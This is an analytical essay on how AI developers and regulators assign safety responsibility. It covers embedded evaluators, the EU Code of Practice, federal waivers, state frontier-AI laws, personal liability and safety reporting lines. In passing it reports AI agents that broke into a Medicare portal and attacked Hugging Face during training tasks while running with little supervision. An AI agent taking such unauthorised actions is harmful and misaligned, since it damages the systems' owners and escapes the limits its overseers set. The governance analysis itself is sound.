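METR also got access more than a month after the attack, and it was investigating the agents. Anyone investigating the company would have to find out who let 1,200 agents run with so little supervision, who received the first alarm and what that person did next. Those answers are in emails and people's memories, and a developer has more reason to withhold them than its models' messages.

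Ordinary pre-release evaluations give outsiders less time. Apollo Research, for example, had three days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report achieved more because METR could use the company's private figures and still disagree with the company publicly. The accord's third layer requires roughly this kind of access and freedom to disagree.

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for long periods instead of visiting before a launch. Anthropic committed to admitting them whatever its competitors did. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

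Embedding evaluators in a company could fix the main weaknesses that Schuett sees in outside audits. Outside auditors often lack context, companies are reluctant to show them confidential research, and an audit captures only one moment. An embedded evaluator learns which team is worried about which model, and she is still there when the model changes. But after a year of working with the research staff, she may be as reluctant to embarrass them as an internal auditor who has grown close to management. If METR or another non-profit employs her, it will also want to keep the access that its other work depends on.

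A company's pledges matter less than the terms on which outside evaluators work. Evaluators need access to training runs and incident records as well as finished models. They also need to be able to contact the board committee or the trust without going through the safety executive, and only that body should be able to end their work early. The company can reasonably ask them not to publish trade secrets or unfixed security flaws.

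Outside evaluators also need to know whom they may warn. An evaluator embedded with OpenAI's security team might have read about the Medicare breach weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. Unless her contract allowed her to tell someone outside OpenAI, she would have had to wait for the company to notify the agency.

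## Named persons in law and regulation

OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in, and outsiders still don't know who decided to wait. A legislature could respond by requiring the company to warn victims within 48 hours. It could require the company to put a particular employee in charge of warnings, with the power to send them. It could also fine that employee, or ban her from the job, if a warning went out late through her own fault.

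When a law requires a company to act, the company can still decide who does what. The law can also require it to assign the task to someone, but only the company faces a penalty if that person neglects the task, unless the law makes them personally liable too.

AI law so far mostly requires companies to take certain actions, though a few rules also require them to assign responsibility to particular people. None of the AI rules below makes a senior safety executive personally liable for an unsafe release, but she can still be liable under older laws on fraud, obstruction and company management.

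### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Commitment 8 of the code, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts.

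| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces the risk | A board committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risk and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or product development |
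| Assurance | Telling the board whether all this is adequate | Someone like a head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

This is close to the three lines model, with the board above it, but the last column is optional. A company that signs the Code promises only to define the four responsibilities clearly and to allocate them in a way that suits its structure. Under the Code, a company that follows the last column is presumed to have kept that promise. A company that allocates the responsibilities differently will presumably have to persuade the Commission's AI Office that its arrangement works.

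The condition on support and monitoring would prevent Anthropic from relying on the presumption if it gave that responsibility to Jared Kaplan, because he is both its Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief science officer. The company could instead treat Kaplan as an owner of the risk and have another executive do the monitoring. But under Anthropic's policy, Kaplan and the chief executive decide whether the risk assessment is good enough, so the other executive might be able to do little more than object.

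The Code also doesn't specify who accepts the risk. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risk is acceptable, but none of the four responsibilities includes making that determination. It seems to fit best under ownership, in which case the head of research could be the one who accepts the risk of his own model, while the executive who monitors him can only object.

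The Code is more helpful to a safety executive on resources. Under it, management must oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. An executive who has to borrow processors from the research department could cite that commitment.

Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, so a comparable rule in Australia would have required a report by 17 August, more than three weeks before the company's email. The report would have gone to a regulator, however, and the Code doesn't require the developer to warn the server's owner.

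The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that following the Code is voluntary and that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The underlying duties are compulsory, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Any fine falls on the company. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so even a strict reading would leave out almost every business that uses AI.

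### Article 26 and the person who watches the system

Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems, such as the employer with the résumé scorer, must assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. Deployers must also give those people the support they need.

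Article 26 doesn't define that authority, but Article 14, which concerns the design of these systems, is a good guide to what it should include. Under Article 14, the overseer should be able to disregard an output and stop the system. If a recruiter notices that everyone with a career gap scores near the bottom, she should be able to switch the scorer off. If her manager can tell her to finish the hiring round first, she doesn't have that authority, even if she has the title.

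The employer also has duties that depend on the overseer. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell staff and their representatives before using it on them. If the employer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator. In practice, the employer will often learn of such a danger only if the overseer reports it.

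An organisational chart can show that the recruiter has the job, but a record of the times she overrode the scorer, and of what her manager did next, would be much better evidence of her authority. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes teams that point to a chart and assume it is enough to satisfy the rule.

Article 26 does not apply yet. The European Union's July 2026 amendments postponed it and the other high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

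Systems already in use when the new rules start to apply are also exempt, unless their design later changes significantly. A private employer that installs a scorer in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never owe Article 26 duties for it. The employer would therefore have a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that made the scorer fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

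Penalties under the Act apply to "operators", the businesses that supply or use the systems. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. The recruiter who failed to monitor the scorer may lose her job, but the Act doesn't fine her for her employer's breach.

### Federal chief AI officers and their waivers

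OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires the chief AI officer of a larger U.S. federal agency to be a senior executive or the equivalent and to deal regularly with leaders such as the deputy secretary. The deputy secretary chairs the agency's AI governance board, and the officer is vice-chair.

Before waiving a safeguard for a high-impact system, the officer must have a risk assessment of that system in its particular setting. The officer must then state in writing that following the rule would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. For example, an agency might need a flood-warning model before the next storm but be unable to finish full testing by then. The officer cannot delegate the decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The officer must also certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and the agency generally has to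 publish a summary of the waiver.

So an identifiable person grants the waiver and has to give reasons. But the waiver rules contain no fine or ban for an officer who waives a safeguard recklessly, which leaves discipline to the agency. The officer also has a reason to grant waivers freely, since MeriTalk quotes a White House fact sheet under which these officers are to be "change agents and AI advocates". Some agencies have set a stricter standard. The National Law Review reports that the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

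Agencies have issued few waivers so far. They had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems, and FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Energy Department was one of the few with a waiver, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the department didn't classify the tool as high-impact.

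Agencies also avoided the high-impact safeguards by reclassifying systems. The Energy Department moved two Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Reclassification removes every high-impact safeguard, whereas a waiver may remove only one. It also takes less effort than a waiver. An official who wants to exclude a system from a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact must notify the chief AI officer in writing, but OMB sees the document only if it asks.

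The new labels may well be correct, since an office assistant isn't an obvious threat to anyone's rights. The deadline also had some effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact systems or moved them back to an earlier stage. Still, naming the person who can grant exceptions achieves less if her colleagues can avoid needing one by reclassifying a system. The chief AI officer can reverse a reclassification at any time, and it would be useful to publish whether officers ever do.

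### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure developers carry it out, according to DLA Piper (2025). Developers must review the framework every year and, if they materially change it, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also cover risks from developers' internal use of their models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This requirement matters here because the Medicare agent was an internal model.

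This is a duty to act, so a developer could probably comply by publishing a statement that a committee reviews the framework every month, without identifying anyone who can stop a release.

California does single out safety staff for protection. The act's whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can sue an employer that retaliates against them and recover their lawyers' fees, although only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches of the act, according to Wilson Sonsini. A technical reviewer can therefore sue if her manager demotes her for reporting a catastrophic danger.

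New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower provisions, and neither New York nor California requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois went further with SB 315 in 2026. The framework must describe how the developer ensures "the framework is actually implemented", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An independent auditor must check the company's compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

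The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for implementation", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Of the AI rules discussed here, this requirement comes closest to testing whether a safety executive has any power. A good auditor would find out how many releases the executive had opposed, what happened to each, and who controlled her computing budget. By contrast, the auditor under the White House Accord only has to assess whether controls operate as intended.

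The audits' effectiveness will depend on auditors' access to documents. Developers may restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on site, which is reasonable for trade secrets but slows an auditor comparing a hundred emails. A federal law could displace the state audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois will list federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and that complying with them could satisfy the state's requirements.

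Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for internal reports and to send officers and directors a quarterly summary of the disclosures. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so victims have no right to sue under it, and it doesn't make the "senior personnel" personally liable. But an executive who has repeatedly received summaries describing the same fault will find it hard to claim later that she didn't know about it.

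### Three older regimes that name a person

Aviation, finance and medicine have had longer to work out what a named person should control and what she should risk.

| | Accountable executive, US aviation | Senior manager, UK finance | Qualified Person, EU medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Final authority over operations, with control of money and staff | The area set out in a written statement of responsibilities | To certify each batch or refuse to |
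| Exposure | No special personal penalty in the safety rules, which regulators enforce mainly against the company | Fines and bans for failing to take reasonable steps | Suspension, professional discipline and penalties under national law |

Federal Aviation Administration rules require an airline to identify one accountable executive, often its chief executive, who is ultimately responsible for safety. The executive must appoint managers to look for hazards, check whether precautions work and report back. If one of them finds that tired crews are making mistakes, the executive can hire more pilots or cancel flights. The airline must also specify which levels of management may accept a safety risk.

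The two jobs are separate because a safety manager rarely controls the budget, and the executive who does rarely has time to study every hazard. An airline with both roles could not plausibly blame a crash on the safety manager alone. At OpenAI, Sam Altman would be the equivalent of the accountable executive and Dylan Scandinaro the equivalent of the safety manager.

**Finance.** The UK introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after regulators had punished very few bankers over the financial crisis. Regulators approve senior managers before they take up their posts. If the bank then breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for the area where it happened, but they must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The government had planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but dropped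 the idea before it took effect. A separate offence, for reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail, carries up to seven years in prison.

One case under the regime resembles an AI release. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB managed its supplier properly, and had too easily accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready. A safety executive who approves a model because the product team says the filters are finished takes a similar risk with other people's safety, but no comparable regime would fine her for it.

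**Medicine.** Under the EU's 2001 medicines directive, a manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person available, with relevant scientific education and practical experience. A batch can't go on sale until the Qualified Person certifies in a register that the company made and checked it in accordance with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. Member states must ensure that Qualified Persons fulfil their duties, through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and can suspend them during proceedings against them.

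The Qualified Person's veto is the strongest of the three and the most tempting to copy. If AI companies copied it, each version of a model would be a batch, so GPT-6.1 Astra would need a new signature even though GPT-6 Astra already had one. But the Qualified Person checks a batch against a standard set by others, such as how much of the active ingredient a tablet must contain, and regulators have already decided whether the medicine is worth its side effects. A frontier model has no such authorisation, so whoever certified it would first have to decide what counts as safe enough. The role would suit the résumé scorer better, once the employer had agreed how far a career gap may lower a score.

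### Personal liability in three American cases

An American safety executive can already face personal consequences under general law. Two cases about security chiefs and one about a head of personnel show roughly when this can happen.

In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, arranged to pay them $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was then investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach, and Sullivan, who had recently testified to the commission, didn't tell it about the new breach. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and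 a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

The jury convicted Sullivan for the concealment, not for the hack itself. A safety executive who wrongly accepts a risk in good faith is in a very different position from one who hides the resulting harm from an investigator. On the published facts, OpenAI's slow warning to Services Australia also looks different from Sullivan's case, since the company did eventually report the breach itself. However, a named officer can be the easiest person to prosecute even when others knew. Sullivan had told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, about the breach, and prosecutors never charged Kalanick.

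In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. Russian state hackers had planted malicious code in SolarWinds' widely used network software, which gave them a way into government agencies and businesses. A judge threw out most of the case in July 2024 but let the commission pursue fraud claims over a security statement on the company's website. In November 2025 the commission dropped the rest, and it cannot bring the same claims again. Brown was a defendant for two years and was never found liable.

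For a safety executive, the lesson is mostly about public statements. Risk Reports and system cards describe a company's safeguards, and investors can read them too. If an executive states in a signed report that filters stop 99% of attacks when her own reviewers have measured 90%, she may face more legal risk than a colleague who publishes the lower figure and launches anyway, though both choices leave the public less safe.

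In the McDonald's ruling of January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers owe a duty of oversight under company law, which courts had previously applied mainly to directors. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's former global head of personnel, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. The judge held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own area and report serious warnings to their superiors or the board. The ruling established that officers can be sued for breaching this duty, but it didn't find Fairhurst liable.

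OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so the duty applies to their officers. Roughly, a safety executive cannot deliberately remain ignorant or do nothing about a report that a model is dangerous. A breach is hard to prove because shareholders must show bad faith, and even a bad honest mistake isn't enough. Shareholders also sue on the company's behalf, so any damages normally go to the company. A hospital that suffers an attack, or a job applicant denied an interview, would have to rely on some other law.

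### Whether personal liability makes systems safer

The case for personal liability starts with how the consequences of a disaster are distributed. If a model causes one, strangers suffer the harm and shareholders pay the fine, while the executive who approved the model may already have collected her bonus. Making her liable shifts a small share of the consequences onto someone who can still prevent the disaster. It also strengthens her objections in meetings, because a head of product will find it harder to dismiss the risk that she could be banned than a general statement of concern.

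Some of the best evidence on personal liability comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bankers could lose personal wealth if their banks failed. New laws then protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so a banker who married after the change had less to lose than one who married before. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran found that banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

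This suggests that liability changes what managers do, as well as what they say about it. But the manager of a failing bank loses his own money within a few years, and he can watch the losses build up in the accounts. The harm to the applicant with the career gap never appears in any accounts. A safety executive might also discount a very unlikely catastrophe, especially one so severe that nobody could collect a fine afterward.

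Evidence on the UK's regime is more recent and much weaker. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had improved individuals' behaviour. But they were answering their own regulator, and few firms would tell it that their managers' behaviour had not changed.

Critics reply that people who fear legal consequences protect themselves first. Medicine offers a fairly clean test, because American service members on active duty cannot sue over negligent care in military hospitals, while their families can. In *Defensive Medicine*, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) used this difference and the closure of some military hospitals to estimate the effect of the threat of a lawsuit. They found suggestive evidence that removing the threat cut spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

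A safety executive could waste effort in the same way, by ordering tests that will look thorough in court and neglecting unusual ones that might find something. The damage to record-keeping could be worse. A reviewer's statement of what she didn't test is often the most useful sentence in her report, and a lawyer worried about liability will want to delete it. However, an extra scan adds little when doctors already know the diagnosis, while extra testing of a frontier model may reveal an ability nobody suspected. If defensive conduct cost AI developers 5% of their testing budgets, that might be worthwhile, but not if it also made people stop writing down their doubts.

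The threat of liability may also put off good candidates, although the evidence is thin. In a 2024 survey by BlackFog, a company that sells security software, 70% of security leaders said that stories of colleagues being held personally liable had worsened their opinion of the job. People may still accept a job they dislike, and OpenAI filled its well-paid but stressful Head of Preparedness post. Careful candidates may be the most likely to refuse, because they read the statement of responsibilities and notice that it gives them no power to stop anything.

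Companies can reduce an executive's personal liability with insurance or by promising to pay her legal costs. This makes recruitment easier but weakens the incentive that liability creates. British financial regulators forbid firms to pay an individual's regulatory fine, so the executive still bears some of the cost, but the firm can pay for her lawyer.

Both sides have a point, because the effect of naming a person depends largely on whom the law names and what it punishes. A rule that punished a safety executive for every serious accident would encourage executives to hide problems and attract reckless or desperate people to the job. The British test of reasonable steps is better, because an executive can satisfy it before anyone knows how the release will turn out. It should apply first to whoever controls the money and the launch date, as in aviation. The safety executive should answer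 for her own part of the work, including whether she read the test report, passed on the warnings and told the truth about both.

The hospital group's executive would have little to fear from such a rule. If her agent passed the longer test and later put a patient with a tumour on the routine list, her file would contain 3,000 test results, a signed limit and her reasons for leaving 200 patients to the nurses. If the chief executive had overruled her to save a week, the file would also contain his written order, and the regulator should investigate him first.

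## Whether safety should report to research, to the chief executive or to the board

Even when a law requires a company to appoint a safety executive, the company usually chooses her boss. The boss normally sets her pay, hears her warnings first and can dismiss her. At an AI developer, the boss could be the head of research, the chief executive or a committee of the board. Each choice has a drawback. The head of research built the model she is judging, the chief executive set the launch date, and the directors meet only a few times a year.

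The same question arises lower in the company. Suppose an engineer works on the filters meant to stop the frontier model from writing attacks on hospital software. In March she discovers that they miss attacks split into small steps, and that fixing them would delay the launch from April to June. If she reports to the manager who is training the model, he hears the bad news first and may persuade her that it can wait. If she works for a separate safety department, she can tell someone who has no stake in the April launch, but she might not have known the filters well enough to find the fault.

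### The case for a separate line

People who want safety to sit outside research argue that companies reward builders for speed, which biases their judgement of risk. They want a separate reporting line so that warnings can reach someone with the power to act without going through those builders.

The reward for speed can outweigh a researcher's fear of disaster. Suppose she will get a $200,000 bonus for an on-time launch and would lose $2 million in shares if the model caused a catastrophe. If she puts the chance of that at 1 in 100, her expected loss is $20,000, a tenth of the bonus. Her financial interest therefore favours the launch, because neither figure includes the harm a catastrophe would do to others, such as hospitals.

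But everyone above her wants the launch too. A chief executive may own shares worth billions, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public. Moving the safety department from research to the chief executive's office may only give it another boss who is impatient to launch. It would be better protected reporting to a board committee, provided the committee's members don't depend on the share price.

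The claim about bias has some experimental support. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer had pairs of students negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit over a traffic accident, for real money. Both students read the same case file and could earn a bonus for correctly guessing what a judge would award. Among pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned afterwards. A personal stake seems to bias how people read evidence, even when they are paid to be accurate.

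A company could reduce this bias without reorganising by having reviewers grade the test results before they learn the launch date, though it is hard to keep that date secret from the people testing the product. Safety specialists also have a stake in the decision, and an executive whom the company blames for harm but never for delay may read the same results too pessimistically. Even so, a chief executive who hears reasoned arguments from both an optimist and a pessimist is better informed than one who hears only from the optimist.

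The claim that a separate reporting line gets warnings to someone who can act is the easiest of the three to challenge. A separate department may know only what researchers choose to tell it, whereas the engineer who found the fault in March was useful because she worked on the filters every day. The person the department warns can also ignore the warning.

### The case for working inside research

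Supporters of integration argue that researchers make most of the choices that affect a model's safety early, such as which data to leave out, which behaviour to reward and whether the model may use the internet while it learns. Engineers can add a filter in a few weeks, but removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model is much harder. People outside the research team hear of the early choices late, when changing them is expensive. Supporters also argue that the people who build a model should be responsible for the risks they create, because otherwise they will treat safety as another department's problem.

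The Medicare break-in fits the point about timing, since it happened during a training task, before there was a finished product to review. But some dangers become apparent only after a model is built. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity after long experiments with the model. Even a company that gets every early choice right therefore needs someone who can refuse a release if testing reveals an unexpected danger.

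The complaint that safety staff outside research get involved too late is realistic. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that teams often consulted them only after training a model. But this happens mainly because nobody invites outsiders to the early meetings. A company can include a safety engineer in those meetings and give them access to the training logs while having them report to another department.

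Ownership is the best of the three arguments for integration, and it applies to the safeguards as well as the model. A research manager who has to pay for repairs from his own budget will take more care than one who can leave them to somebody else. But this doesn't mean he should approve his own work, just as cities still inspect restaurants even though the owners are responsible for keeping their kitchens clean.

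Most of this concerns where safety staff work, while the case for separation is mainly about who judges the result and whom they can tell. A company can therefore accept much of both arguments. OpenAI's recent changes show how hard it is for outsiders to know whether a company has done so.

### OpenAI's merger of July 2026

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and ran its Safety Systems department from 2024 until July 2026. His work covered model alignment, the rules for rewarding models in training, and tests for dangerous capabilities (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

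Mark Chen, the chief research officer, then told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice-president of research and the head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under her. Heidecke told staff that he was leaving. According to the newsletter post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, Glaese reports to Chen.

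So if Jain wants to stop a model and the researchers disagree, the dispute goes to Glaese, who is responsible for both sides, and then to Chen, whose main job is research. It reaches Sam Altman only after that, unless Jain bypasses them.

Public accounts don't seem to establish whom Heidecke reported to before the merger. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead, so the department may not have been very independent before. If Heidecke already reported to Chen, the merger put one more manager between them, but if he reported to Altman, it was a much bigger change.

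Chen gave two reasons, both of which PYMNTS quotes from Wired's report. The first, in the memo, was that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. The second, in a separate statement, was that safety should be part of developing frontier models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

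The second reason is a good one and summarises the case for integration. The first supports both sides. If a model takes three months from training to launch instead of nine, a separate department has less time to learn about it, which favours putting safety staff inside the team. But the team is also under more pressure and has less time to reconsider, so it becomes more valuable to have someone independent who can say no. A direct role in shaping launch decisions also doesn't give safety staff the power to block a launch.

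According to the newsletter post, OpenAI's new structure matters much more than the number of safety leaders who have left. That seems right, because people leave companies for all sorts of reasons, while a reporting line affects every later dispute.

Defenders of the merger can point out that it left the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee in place. But the group adds less if most of its members report to Glaese or Chen, because its review is then part of research too.

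### Later changes and earlier teams

The arrangement may have changed again within weeks. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given biological risk, cyber risk and other subjects to senior staff in existing teams. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had disbanded the team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it now called head of safety.

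Both sides agree that separate leaders handle separate dangers, but they differ over whether this still amounts to a team. Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture. According to OpenAI, Jain brings that picture together, which could work if she has time. A model that is slightly worrying in each of biology, cyberattacks and self-improvement might pass three separate reviews, so somebody has to notice the combination. OpenAI's published reply didn't mention Dylan Scandinaro, the Head of Preparedness, so his place in this structure is unclear.

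Several other people with safety or ethics duties left that summer. Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, the ethicist Chloé Bakalar, the former safety team leader Sandhini Agarwal and the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left too. One of Axios's sources called the departures an overdue clearing out of weak leaders, while Wired described a messy reorganisation of the alignment teams. With so many executives leaving at once, the safety departures were not necessarily all protests.

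By his own account, David Robinson left OpenAI in protest in the autumn. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken and that it wasn't careful enough as it hurried between launches. News reports disagree about his job. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, an interview for the American broadcaster NPR, calls him a safety lead. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* says he took charge of the Safety Systems team in 2024, but that is when Heidecke became its head. Robinson's own description, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, is narrower and probably the most reliable. He says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied each major launch.

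In that job he could see how the company handled evidence just before a release, though not necessarily who made the final decision. He asked for more expertise from other safety-conscious fields, and for new science to make sure models behave well when nobody is watching. Neither is a request for a different reporting line. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators, improving its monitoring, and pausing training or holding models back when necessary.

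OpenAI had closed several safety teams before the merger. In May 2024 it dissolved Superalignment, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, and that October it dissolved its AGI Readiness team. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, resigned, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). The Mission Alignment team closed in February 2026. Its leader, Achiam, became chief futurist and resigned a few days before the news of Heidecke's exit, according to Gizmodo.

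OpenAI's Superalignment team was part of research and was co-led by the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, but that evidently didn't guarantee it computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but the team got only 1% to 2%, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew.

Wired reported the merger on 10 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began the next day. The timing is not evidence that one caused the other. Engineers had presumably designed the test and its network well before, and another OpenAI agent had already broken into the Medicare portal in June, under the old structure. Blaming the merger would require evidence that it removed a check or delayed a warning, and none is public. The merger also can't have been a response to the attack, since it came first. The reported break-up of the Preparedness team came after the attack,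 but the company described it as streamlining before its flotation.

### Reporting lines at Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

On paper, Microsoft keeps approval further from research than the other companies do. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) describes an Office of Responsible AI that sets company-wide rules, and a Responsible AI Council under the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. A board committee oversees the programme. Product divisions also have their own responsible AI leads, so some of the expertise is close to the engineers. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, receive the test results for a risky model and decide whether to deploy it.

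Google DeepMind relies more on councils. Under version 2 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from February 2025, the company's plan for dealing with a dangerous capability goes to one or more of them for approval. *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a company post from the same year, said that Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. One leader comes from research and the other from outside it. A council can combine knowledge of the research with some distance from it, but it can easily become unclear who in a committee is responsible, and the framework doesn't name one person who is accountable for the council's decision.

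At Anthropic, approval is very close to research because Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is also chief science officer. The company offsets this with an escalation route to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

| Company | Who approves | Closeness to research | Route above the executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024–25 documents | Executives in charge of AI governance | Mostly outside it | A board committee oversees the programme |
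| Google DeepMind, 2025 documents | One or more internal councils | Mixed | No clear route in the framework |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | The scaling officer and the chief executive | Very close | Decisions and criticism go to the board and the trust |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework and 2026 merger | The chief executive or his delegate, after advice | Safety teams inside research | A board committee oversees decisions |

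The Microsoft and Google documents are old enough that some of these people may have changed positions. More importantly, a published reporting line doesn't show how often people use it to raise warnings. Older industries offer better evidence on that.

### The loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the launch of the space shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam fell off its fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. When the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the hole, and all seven astronauts died.

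The independent Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam that damaged the shuttle's wing. Its 2003 report found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which there were usable pictures. The tank was not supposed to shed debris that could damage the shuttle, but foam had come off so often without disaster that managers treated it as a maintenance problem. They were also trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for an important piece of the space station. During the flight, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage, but managers obtained none.

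This is decent evidence for two premises of the separation argument. The managers were under pressure to keep to a schedule, and they interpreted an ambiguous risk in the way that suited the schedule. But the warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, and some engineers shared the managers' view of foam.

NASA's experience suggests that a separate reporting line may not be enough on its own. Before the Columbia accident, the agency already had a safety office at headquarters and safety staff at its centres. Some of them attended the meetings about the foam strike, but the investigators found that they were passive and didn't pass on the engineers' concerns. They depended on the shuttle programme for money and couldn't do detailed analyses of their own.

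The investigators therefore recommended an independent technical authority of engineers, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch and decide which events counted as abnormal, so a manager could no longer reclassify falling foam as routine just because a launch was due.

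For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a group that can run its own tests on its own computing power and has sole authority to exempt a model from a safety requirement. A small office that only reads other people's reports would repeat the weakness the investigators criticised.

There was no controlled test of a separate safety authority. One comparison was with a submarine safety programme that the US Navy began after losing a submarine in 1963. No submarine certified under the programme had sunk by the time of the comparison. The Navy also had money, discipline and decades of experience with similar vessels, so the separate authority may explain only part of this record.

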